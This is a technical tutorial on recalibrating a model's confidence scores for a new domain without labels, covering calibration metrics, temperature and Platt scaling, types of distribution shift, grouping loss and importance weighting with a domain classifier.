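# Recalibrating Model Confidence for a New Domain Without Labels

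## What is recalibration for a new domain without labels?

Many machine-learning models give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the probability that the answer is correct. That reading is often wrong. For example, a model may assign 0.9 to each answer in a set when only 70% of them are correct. Recalibration corrects these numbers after training. It normally needs labels, which here are answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Recalibration without labels tries to make the same correction for a new kind of input, where the model already gives answers but nobody has marked them.

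Suppose a language model answers trivia questions. Its operators grade a few thousand answers and fit a small correction to its confidence scores, after which about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. Then they use the corrected model on medical questions. It still assigns confidence 0.8 to many answers, but the share of those that are correct could be 80% or 55%. The operators have thousands of medical questions but no clinician to grade the answers, so they can't find out. Trivia is the source domain, where graded examples exist, and medicine is the target domain, where the model is in use and only ungraded inputs are available.

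A model's confidence can go wrong in this way even if the model stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress that calibration depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model. Their paper, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studies language models that judge other models' answers.

### Confidence and correctness in a language model

The obvious measure of an image classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class, but a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways, which may give different results.

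One measure of confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens (the word pieces that the model produces one at a time). On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option. For free text, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, describe the usual choice as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$ for a response of $m$ tokens, so that long answers do not get a low score merely for being long. When a model reasons at length before answering, most of its tokens have little to do with the final answer, so a common remedy is to take the mean over the answer tokens alone. Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level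 Temperature Scaling*, sample several responses, group those that mean the same, and compute a confidence for each group.

Another candidate is a percentage that the model states when the prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a percentage given before the model reasons from one given afterwards. The earlier percentage estimates the model's chance of solving the question, averaged over the attempts it might make. The later one estimates the chance that the specific answer it produced is correct.

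The model can also estimate whether a finished answer is true. The prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab collect confidence this way, as a single number between 0 and 1. The method takes little compute, but the model doesn't always return a usable number. For one of their judges, 21% of the replies contained none, and they entered 0.5 in those cases.

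Correctness is simpler to define: $Y = 1$ if the answer is right and $Y = 0$ otherwise. Someone still has to choose the grading rule. Multiple-choice answers can be graded with an answer key and code with unit tests, while a second language model often grades free text.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Write $S$ for the confidence. A model is calibrated in a domain if, for every value $s$,

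$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s.$$

The left-hand side, as a function of $s$, is the reliability curve. The curve lies on the diagonal for a calibrated model and below it for an overconfident one.

Without recalibration, a language model's confidence seldom matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model is not the best calibrated.

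The most common error measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $n$ answers by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average across bins. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and it is noisy when there are few graded answers.

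The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to half of its answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.5 to the other half, of which 50% are right. Both have an ECE of zero, although Model A's confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for Model A and 0.17 for Model B. In a real example, one training method that Finlay and colleagues tested gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023, among the lowest in their comparison, but the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

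### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A calibrator is a map $g$ from raw confidence to adjusted confidence. Two simple ones recur throughout this literature.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, $T > 0$. A model that chooses among $K$ options computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option and turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by $T$ first:

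$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A stated percentage comes without option scores. In that case the calibrator works on the logit of the confidence itself, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and converts back with the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right).$$

A confidence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. With $T = 2$, the calibrator takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. A $T$ below 1 pushes confidence away from 0.5. No value of $T$ changes a confidence of exactly 0.5, so this form of the calibrator cannot correct a model whose answers at 0.5 are right only 30% of the time.

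Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset $b$ to a slope $a$:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr).$$

The offset $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$ at every confidence level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats temperature scaling as the special case where $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$.

To fit either map, the operators take graded source answers and choose the parameters that minimize the log loss:

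$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\,y_i \ln g(s_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\bigl(1-g(s_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

When option scores are available, they minimize the average of $-\ln p_k$, where $k$ is the right option. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. ECE lacks this property, as we saw with Model A, so it is a poor objective for fitting.

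At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, which gives $\sum_i (g(s_i) - y_i) = 0$. Fitted Platt scaling therefore makes average confidence equal to average accuracy on the source data. If the model is right 75% of the time on trivia, the offset reflects that 75%, and it is applied to the medical questions whether or not it fits them. Temperature scaling has no offset and need not satisfy this condition, but its one parameter can also be wrong for the new domain. Given the pattern Michael and colleagues report, easy source questions may require a $T$ below 1 to correct underconfidence, and the same $T$ would make overconfidence worse on hard target questions.

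These small maps work well when graded answers from the right domain exist. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters on medical exam questions with answer keys. The raw ECE was between 0.242 and 0.486, and a single temperature reduced it by 82% to 93%. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also reports that a calibrator fitted on validation data works on test data from the same distribution. Adding parameters to the calibrator does not necessarily help. On short question-answering tasks, Lamb and colleagues found that one temperature for all tokens beat both a version of Platt scaling with separate parameters for each vocabulary item and a small network that predicts a temperature for each token.

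### Why a good ranking is not good calibration

When applied to the confidence, temperature scaling with any $T > 0$ and Platt scaling with any $a > 0$ are strictly increasing, so they keep the answers in the same order from most to least confident.

The usual measure of that order is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. A strictly increasing calibrator $g$ cannot change AUROC, because $g(s) > g(s')$ exactly when $s > s'$. Across the 448 combinations of judge, source task and target task in Afrin and Shihab's data, average AUROC was 0.611 both before and after temperature scaling, while average ECE fell from 0.393 to 0.281. So if AUROC stays the same when a model moves from trivia to medicine, that is no evidence that answers with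 a confidence of 0.8 are still correct 80% of the time.

Dividing all the logits by $T$ keeps the order of the options within each question, so it never changes the chosen answer. With three or more options, though, it can change which of two questions has the higher top probability, because each top probability depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options.

Whether confidence scores need to be calibrated depends on their use. Operators who want only the most confident fifth of the answers need only a ranking. On English exam questions, Mariya cut one model's error rate from 0.439 to 0.098 that way. Operators who accept every answer with confidence above 0.8, expecting at most one error in five, need calibration. Some papers blur this distinction, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" throughout to mean ranking.

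### What the operators have and what they lack

The operators have a question, a confidence and a grade $(x_i, s_i, y_i)$ for each source example, but only a question and a confidence $(x_j, s_j)$ for each target example. Collecting the target confidences takes only computing time, since the model will answer any question it receives. The operators can use these data to plot how confidence is distributed in both domains, compare the averages, and measure how much the two sets of questions differ.

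They have none of the target grades $y_j$, so they cannot compute accuracy, ECE, Brier score or log loss on the target domain. As a result, they cannot fit a calibrator to the target in the ordinary way or check whether a label-free adjustment has worked.

If confidences are calibrated in the target domain, their average equals the share of correct answers there, because averaging $P(Y=1 \mid S)$ over all values of $S$ gives $P(Y=1)$. A perfect label-free calibrator would therefore give the model's accuracy on medical questions that nobody has graded. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves a general form of this for two-class classifiers. A perfect solution to any one of three problems (calibration on the target, estimating the share of positives there, and predicting accuracy there) yields perfect solutions to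 the other two. Neither calibration nor accuracy prediction is possible without grades unless one assumes something about how the two domains are related.

### Three ways in which domains can differ

The usual assumptions are about which part of the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ stays the same across domains. Let $P_s$ be the source distribution and $P_t$ the target distribution.

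Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same ($P_s(X) \neq P_t(X)$ but $P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$). For example, during the Olympics, the players of a quiz app ask more about sport and less about geography, but the model is as likely to get any particular question right as before. The operators can therefore reweight the graded source questions to match the new mix.

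Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so $P_s(Y) \neq P_t(Y)$ but $P_s(X \mid Y) = P_t(X \mid Y)$. Moreo gives the example of a classifier that reads chest X-rays when an epidemic arrives. Many more patients have the illness, $Y$, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as before. For a language model, $Y$ is whether an answer is correct, so label shift means that only the proportions of right and wrong answers change.

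Conditional shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, after a country replaces its health minister, the model answers "Who is the health minister?" with the same name and the same confidence as before, but the name is now wrong. The term also covers cases where the operators describe each question by only a few measured features, such as its length and vocabulary. If medical questions are harder than trivia questions with the same features, then the probability of a correct answer given those features has changed, even if it has not changed for any fully specified question.

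A real move between domains can mix all three, and the operators aren't told which one they face. In the trivia-to-medicine case, the inputs plainly differ, but the operators would need grades to find out whether the link between inputs and correctness differs too.

### Does calibration survive the move?

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), is the standard reference. They trained classifiers on images, text and online-advertising records, fitted temperatures on ordinary validation data, and then tested on increasingly distorted inputs. For the image sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew, for every method they tried.

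Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE across all the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049. But for the worst quarter of the distortions, the scaled classifier's ECE was still 0.180 or more, so excellent calibration on clean images gave little assurance of good calibration on badly distorted ones. Averaging ten separately trained networks held up better, with a median of 0.037 and an upper quartile of 0.110. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced some of the categorical entries at random, temperature scaling fitted on the source data made calibration worse than no correction, raising median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

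Language models of 2026 show much the same weakness as those 2019 classifiers, though less uniformly. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) includes reliability diagrams for Mistral-7B on data from outside its calibration domain. Temperature scaling reduces the model's overconfidence on this data, but its high-confidence answers are still right less often than their confidence implies.

Finlay and colleagues report fuller numbers for models that learn calibration during training rather than through a map added later. They trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems, rewarding both correct answers and stated confidence that matched the results. They tested the confidence the models stated after reasoning, using held-out mathematics problems and three sets of questions from other fields.

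| Test questions | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 7B model | Accuracy, 30B model | ECE, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics, as in training) | 0.780 | 0.028 | 0.817 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 0.382 | 0.093 | 0.580 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.630 | 0.082 | 0.570 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.050 | 0.296 | 0.049 | 0.399 |

The 7B model's calibration error is roughly three times as high on two of the new sets as on mathematics, and ten times as high on SimpleQA. The mathematics error is slightly understated because the researchers used the same test split to choose which training checkpoint to report. SimpleQA is also an extreme case, with only one answer in twenty correct. The training still helped outside mathematics. Before it, the 7B model's ECE was 0.419 on GPQA and 0.720 on SimpleQA.

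The 30B model on GPQA is the exception. Its accuracy was 24 percentage points lower than on mathematics, but its ECE barely changed, from 0.022 to 0.025, so its stated confidence must have fallen almost as much as its accuracy. A model can therefore stay calibrated through a large change of subject, though this same model did not on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues needed the answer keys to find out where calibration had held.

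## When does a calibrator stay correct in another domain?

A calibrator fitted on trivia questions estimates the reliability curve for trivia. The estimate also holds for medical questions if the medical curve is the same at every confidence level the model gives on them. Writing the curve as an average over inputs helps show what could make the two curves differ.

### The reliability curve as an average

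Let $q(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$ be the probability that the model answers input $x$ correctly. The model computes its confidence from the input, so $S$ is a function of $X$. If chance plays a part in that computation, the random seed must count as part of the input, as Afrin and Shihab note. Then

$$\begin{aligned} P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,P(Y = 1 \mid X, S = s) \mid S = s\,\bigr] \\ &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,q(X) \mid S = s\,\bigr]. \end{aligned}$$

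The first line averages over all inputs that receive confidence $s$. The second drops $S$ from the inner probability because an input already determines its confidence. So the chance of being correct at confidence $s$ is the average of $q$ over the inputs at that level. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is calibrated at confidence 0.7, although it is right 60% of the time in one region of the inputs at that level and 80% of the time in another.

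The average depends on the values of $q$ and on the mix of inputs at each level. Moving to a new domain can therefore affect the curve in three ways.

If the calibration curve is the same in both domains, an accurate estimate of the source curve is also accurate for the target, so an unlabeled method has no error to correct.

The mix of inputs at a confidence level may change while $q$ stays the same. This usually moves the curve, and an unlabeled method can correct for it. The source grades show how often the model is right on each kind of input, and the ungraded target inputs show how common each kind has become. The correction requires overlap, meaning that the source contains every kind of input found in the target, and a way to tell the kinds apart. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows formally that a weighted calibrator approaches calibration on the target, whatever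 the distributions look like, if the operators know how much more common each input is in the target than in the source, or can estimate it with an error that vanishes as data accumulate. Without such an estimate, calibration of this kind probably can't be achieved.

Finally, $q$ itself may change, as in the example of the replaced health minister, and operators can't detect this from ungraded inputs alone. An unlabeled method can then succeed only if the operators assume a particular form for the change, such as label shift.

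### Easy and hard questions at the same confidence

Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to a mixture of easy and hard questions. It answers the easy ones correctly 90% of the time and the hard ones 50% of the time. In the source domain, 75% of the questions at this level are easy, while in the target domain only 25% are. The accuracies are

$$\text{source: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.80, \qquad \text{target: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.60.$$

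At this confidence level, the model is calibrated in the source domain but overconfident by 20 percentage points in the target domain, even though its chance of answering any particular question correctly is the same in both.

The confidence scores may not reveal the problem. If every question in both domains receives 0.8, the two confidence histograms are identical, and a method that uses only confidence cannot detect any difference between the domains. Operators who can tell easy questions from hard ones can take the accuracy on each type (90% and 50%) from the source grades, count the easy and hard questions among the ungraded target inputs, and estimate a target accuracy of 0.60. This works as long as the two percentages still hold in the target domain. If accuracy on hard questions has dropped to 30%, the true figure is 0.45, but the operators still compute 0.60.

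A calibrator that uses only the model's confidence can't be correct in both domains, because it must map every 0.8 to the same number. One that also uses the kind of question could map 0.8 to 0.9 for easy questions and to 0.5 for hard ones, which is correct for any mix of the two. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a method, which calibrates each subgroup of questions separately.

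Grouping loss is the error from giving the same confidence to inputs with different values of $q$. For the Brier score, it is the variance of $q$ among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over the confidence levels. In the example, it is $0.75 \times 0.1^2 + 0.25 \times 0.3^2 = 0.03$ in the source. If the variance at a confidence level is zero, every input there has the same chance of a correct answer, so changing the proportions among them does not change the accuracy at that level. A strictly increasing calibrator, such as temperature scaling of the confidence, cannot reduce this variance because inputs that share a confidence level before the adjustment still share one afterwards.

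### How often do confidence levels mix easy and hard inputs?

Chen and colleagues found a real case with Mistral-7B. They asked the model for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Over all the people together, the reliability curve lay close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indians and Chinese. A service that checked the model on the full list and then used it mainly for questions about Indian and Chinese people would have poorly calibrated confidence, even if the model's answers stayed the same. This problem barely shows in the averaged measure, the estimated grouping loss, which on birth dates was only about a sixth of the already small calibration loss. That estimate is a lower bound, though, and it was more than four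 times as high on questions about who composed a piece of music as on birth dates.

One reason for such mixtures is that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Michael and colleagues describe the simplest account, which comes from research on human judgment. Difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence, so on harder questions accuracy falls further than confidence, and overconfidence grows. The figures in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) fit that account. Across twelve language models, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 0.20 on a standard set of tasks (range −0.03 to 0.41) and 0.42 on hard tasks (range 0.20 to 0.63).

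Tests on source data alone may fail to detect a mixture. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers for grouping loss and found little or none on the standard ImageNet validation photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions of the same kinds of objects. The researchers also tested BART, a language model, on deciding whether a question belongs to a given topic, and found evidence of grouping loss on five new topics but not on the five used in training. If $q$ is constant at some confidence level across all source inputs, reweighting those inputs cannot make it vary. The new variation must therefore come from inputs that were absent or rare in the source, or from a change in $q$, and source grades cannot correct for absent inputs.

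### The expectation consistency condition

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, ask exactly when the curve survives a covariate shift. Their answer, which they also turn into a training loss, is a necessary and sufficient condition. For the probability that an answer is correct, it reads as follows. If $q$ is the same in both domains, then

$$P_s(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = P_t(Y = 1 \mid S = s)$$

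if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_s(X \mid S = s)}[\,q(X)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_t(X \mid S = s)}[\,q(X)\,].$$

The proof applies the two-line derivation above to each domain. This shows that the two equations have equal left sides and equal right sides, so one holds exactly when the other does. A classifier needs one extra step, because covariate shift is an assumption about the true class, while $Y$ here records whether the predicted class matches it. Since the classifier is fixed, the input determines the prediction, so if the probability of each true class given the input is unchanged, $q$ is unchanged too.

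The condition thus nearly restates what it explains, and the operators cannot check it directly because they don't know $q$ on the target inputs. It is still useful because it shows how little the two domains need to have in common. Their inputs may look entirely different as long as average accuracy at each confidence level is the same. The condition also guarantees only that the target curve matches the source curve, so if the source curve is off the diagonal, the target curve is too.

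The paper's example has two classes and a single number $X$ as input. $X$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both domains, with mean −0.5 in the source and +0.5 in the target. The classifier's confidence in class 1 is $S = 1 - X^2/4$, and the true probability of class 1 is $1 - |X|/2$. Only the inputs $X = -1$ and $X = 1$ receive confidence 0.75, and the true probability is 0.5 at both. About 73% of the source inputs with this confidence are at −1, compared with 27% of the target inputs, but the average true probability is 0.5 in both domains because it is the same at both inputs. By the same argument, the true probability at any confidence $s$ is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s}$ in both domains. The classifier is overconfident about class 1 in both, and the same calibrator corrects it in both.

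Both formulas in the example go negative when $|X|$ exceeds 2, which happens for about 7% of the inputs, so the example strictly needs a cutoff there. In general, calibration survives only if the confidence and the true probability are both symmetric around zero, although Dong and colleagues write that symmetry in either one is enough. For example, if the confidence is symmetric but the true probability is 0.9 at −1 and 0.5 at +1, the share of class 1 at confidence 0.75 is 0.79 in the source and 0.61 in the target, nearly the same drop as in the example with easy and hard questions.

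*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) described calibration as brittle and easily lost under minimal covariate shifts. This is compatible with the condition, because even a small shift does harm if $q$ varies widely within a level. In the example with easy and hard questions, each 10-point drop in the share of easy questions lowers accuracy by 4 points. If $q$ is constant within each level, even a large shift does no harm.

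Results on real images are closer to what Pampari and Ermon described. Dong and colleagues calibrated classifiers on source images, then measured the ECE in both domains, using labels for the target images. The ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.162 when a digit classifier moved from two other digit collections to MNIST, from 0.038 to 0.223 between artistic images and photographs, and from 0.015 to 0.558 between ImageNet photographs and sketches. These numbers don't show whether the mix or $q$ was responsible. Overlap is also doubtful, because few photographs resemble a pencil sketch.

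### Why an unchanged curve may still need reweighting

A calibrator fitted on the source can be a poor choice for the target even when the curve is identical in both domains. Fitting gives the operators only the best approximation to the curve that their calibrator can express, and which approximation is best depends on where the scores fall.

Suppose a model uses only two confidence levels. At 0.6 it is right 70% of the time, and at 0.9 it is right 75% of the time, in both domains. In the source domain, 90% of the answers have confidence 0.9, while in the target domain, 90% have confidence 0.6. Temperature scaling has one parameter and cannot raise 0.6 while lowering 0.9, so minimizing log loss fits the temperature mainly to whichever level is more common.

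| Raw confidence | Share correct | Adjusted with $T = 1.97$ (best for source) | Adjusted with $T = 0.96$ (best for target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The source temperature gives a target ECE of 0.13, which is worse than the 0.105 of the raw scores. The best temperature for the target gives 0.10. The operators could find that temperature without target grades by giving more weight to the source answers with confidence 0.6, but the improvement is modest because no single temperature fits both confidence levels. Platt scaling fits both, with a slope of about 0.14 and an offset of about 0.79. These values are correct in either domain, so Platt scaling needs no reweighting here.

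In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) credit this distinction to work by Shimodaira in 2000. A family of models is well specified if it contains the true function, and fitting it to unweighted source data then recovers that function wherever the inputs fall. If the family is misspecified, the unweighted fit gives the best approximation for the source inputs, which can be far from the best one for the target inputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that the same holds for much more flexible models, which can also be misspecified.

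Reweighting is therefore not always harmless. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of well-specified problems, the unweighted fit has the best possible worst-case error rate on the target and needs fewer source examples than the weighted one. If the calibrator is too simple, the operators can either reweight the source examples or use more graded data to fit a calibrator with enough parameters to follow the curve.

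Afrin and Shihab tested both situations with real scores from twelve judge models and simulated outcomes, so that the curve was known and identical in both domains. In one test, the simulated answers were correct 75% of the time below the median score and 25% above it. Their version of Platt scaling cannot fit this drop because it requires a nonnegative slope. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Unweighted Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324 on the target, and weighting reduced it to 0.256. In the other test, the outcomes followed a curve estimated from each judge's real record and the shift was milder, and weighting made almost no difference (0.231 against 0.232).

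The Brier score of 0.256 is a large improvement, but it is no better than assigning 0.5 to every answer, which always scores 0.25. The true curve would have scored about 0.19. Weighting moved the fit toward the best map Platt scaling could express for the target, but even that map was poor.

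## How does importance weighting use unlabeled inputs?

Operators who can sort questions into easy and hard can estimate target accuracy by averaging the source accuracy for each group, weighted by the group's share of the target questions. Importance weighting extends this calculation to unsorted inputs. It weights each graded source example by how common similar inputs are in the target domain relative to the source, then fits the calibrator to the weighted examples. The ungraded target inputs are used only to set the weights.

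### Why weighted source loss equals target loss

The importance weight of an input is

$$w(x) = \frac{P_t(x)}{P_s(x)}.$$

An input that is three times as common in the target as in the source has a weight of 3. Now take any loss $\ell$ for a calibrator $g$, such as log loss or squared error, and write $s(x)$ for the confidence that the model gives on input $x$. For inputs that one can list, the expected loss in the target domain is

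$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\ell(g(S),Y)\bigr] &= \sum_x P_t(x)\sum_y P_t(y \mid x)\,\ell(g(s(x)),y) \\
&= \sum_x P_t(x)\sum_y P_s(y \mid x)\,\ell(g(s(x)),y) \\
&= \sum_x P_s(x)\,w(x)\sum_y P_s(y \mid x)\,\ell(g(s(x)),y) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces $P_t(y \mid x)$ with $P_s(y \mid x)$, which is the covariate-shift assumption. The third line multiplies and divides by $P_s(x)$, which requires overlap, meaning that $P_s(x)$ must be positive wherever $P_t(x)$ is. The last line is the weighted source loss, which contains no target grades. Because it equals the target loss, the same temperature minimizes both.

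If overlap fails, the weighted loss leaves out part of the target. Suppose 30% of the medical questions concern drug doses and none of the trivia questions do. No source example can represent the dose questions, so the weighted loss covers only the other 70% of the target. The true weights then average 0.7 over the source instead of 1, because $\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)]$ is the total target probability of everything the source contains.

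The identity comes from importance sampling, a way to compute an average under one distribution with samples from another. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) cites work on it from 1951. Shimodaira applied it to covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper starts from cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the population. If a survey reached too few young people, for example, analysts can count each young respondent more than once. Shimodaira showed that $w(x)$ is the best weight as the sample grows if the model is misspecified, which is the case in which weighting matters. For moderate-sized samples, the best weights lie somewhere between $w(x)$ and equal weights.

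Twenty years later, several groups used the identity for calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes three early methods that share this design but weight different losses: the Brier score, log loss and ECE. Pampari and Ermon weight the log loss, and Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) weight the Brier score in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

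### The weights for easy and hard questions

In the example with easy and hard questions at confidence 0.8, easy questions make up 75% of the source and 25% of the target, so their weight is $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. Hard questions go from 25% to 75%, so their weight is 3. The calculation for 1,000 graded source answers is as follows.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source answers | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
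| Correct source answers | 675 | 125 | 800 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 3 | |
| Weighted answers | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Weighted correct answers | 225 | 375 | 600 |

The weighted accuracy is 0.60, which is the true target accuracy. Because every answer has the same raw confidence, the weighted log loss depends only on the adjusted value $g$:

$$-0.6\ln g - 0.4\ln(1-g).$$

It is lowest at $g = 0.6$. The temperature that maps 0.8 to 0.6 is the ratio of the two logits,

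$$T = \frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{\ln(0.6/0.4)} = \frac{1.386}{0.405} \approx 3.4.$$

Without weights, the fit gives $T = 1$ and leaves the confidence at 0.8.

The new value is correct only as an average over the target questions, because easy and hard questions still share one confidence.

### Estimating the weights with a domain classifier

The operators rarely know $P_s(x)$ or $P_t(x)$. They could estimate each density from its sample and divide one by the other, as early work on covariate shift did, but estimating the probability of a whole question or photograph is much harder than the original problem. Importance weighting needs only the ratio, and *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) showed how to compute it without estimating either density, using a classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs.

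Pool the inputs from both domains and let $D = 1$ mark a target input and $D = 0$ a source input. Let $\rho$ be the share of target inputs in the pool, $m(x)$ the probability of input $x$ in the pool, and $c(x) = P(D = 1 \mid x)$ the probability that an input $x$ drawn from the pool came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

$$P_t(x) = \frac{c(x)\,m(x)}{\rho}, \qquad P_s(x) = \frac{(1-c(x))\,m(x)}{1-\rho}.$$

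Dividing the first by the second cancels $m(x)$, the term that is hard to estimate:

$$w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples, and the second is the odds that the input came from the target. Suppose the operators have 2,000 source questions and 8,000 target questions, so that $\rho = 0.8$ and the correction is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The pool contains 1,500 easy questions from the source and 2,000 from the target, so the odds for an easy question are 4 to 3 and its weight is $0.25 \times 4/3 = 1/3$. It contains 500 hard questions from the source and 6,000 from the target, so the odds for a hard question are 12 to 1 and its weight is $0.25 \times 12 = 3$. These are the same weights as before, but the operators no longer need to know which questions are hard, provided that the classifier can distinguish them by their text.

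Without the correction, every weight would be four times too large. The fitted temperature would stay the same, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The correction is needed when the operators check that the weights average about 1 or cap them at a fixed value.

The full procedure for temperature scaling has six steps:

1. Collect the source questions with their confidences and grades, and a sample of target questions. Mark each question with its domain and set the grades aside.
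2. Convert every question into a list of numbers, such as word counts or the internal features that a neural network computes.
3. Train a domain classifier on these numbers with log loss, and record $c(x_i)$ for each source question.
4. Turn each $c(x_i)$ into a weight $w_i$ with the formula above.
5. Normalize the weights by dividing them by their mean, so that they average 1 over the source examples.
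6. Choose the $T$ that minimizes the weighted log loss on the graded source examples, and apply it to the target confidences:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Bigl[\,y_i\ln g_T(s_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\bigl(1-g_T(s_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Any other calibrator can replace $g_T$ in the last step. With Platt scaling, the condition that made average confidence equal average accuracy on the source becomes $\sum_i w_i\,(g(s_i) - y_i) = 0$, so the offset reflects the weighted accuracy, which estimates accuracy on the target.

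### What the domain classifier has to get right

The formula uses the domain classifier's probabilities, so these must be calibrated, even if the classifier already guesses the right domain most of the time. With samples of equal size, an input with a true $c$ of 0.8 has a weight of 4. If the classifier outputs 0.9, the weight becomes 9. The same error of 0.1 at a true $c$ of 0.4 only raises the weight from 0.67 to 1. Calibrating the domain classifier is still easier than recalibrating the original model without labels, because the operators know which domain every input came from and can test the domain classifier on held-out inputs.

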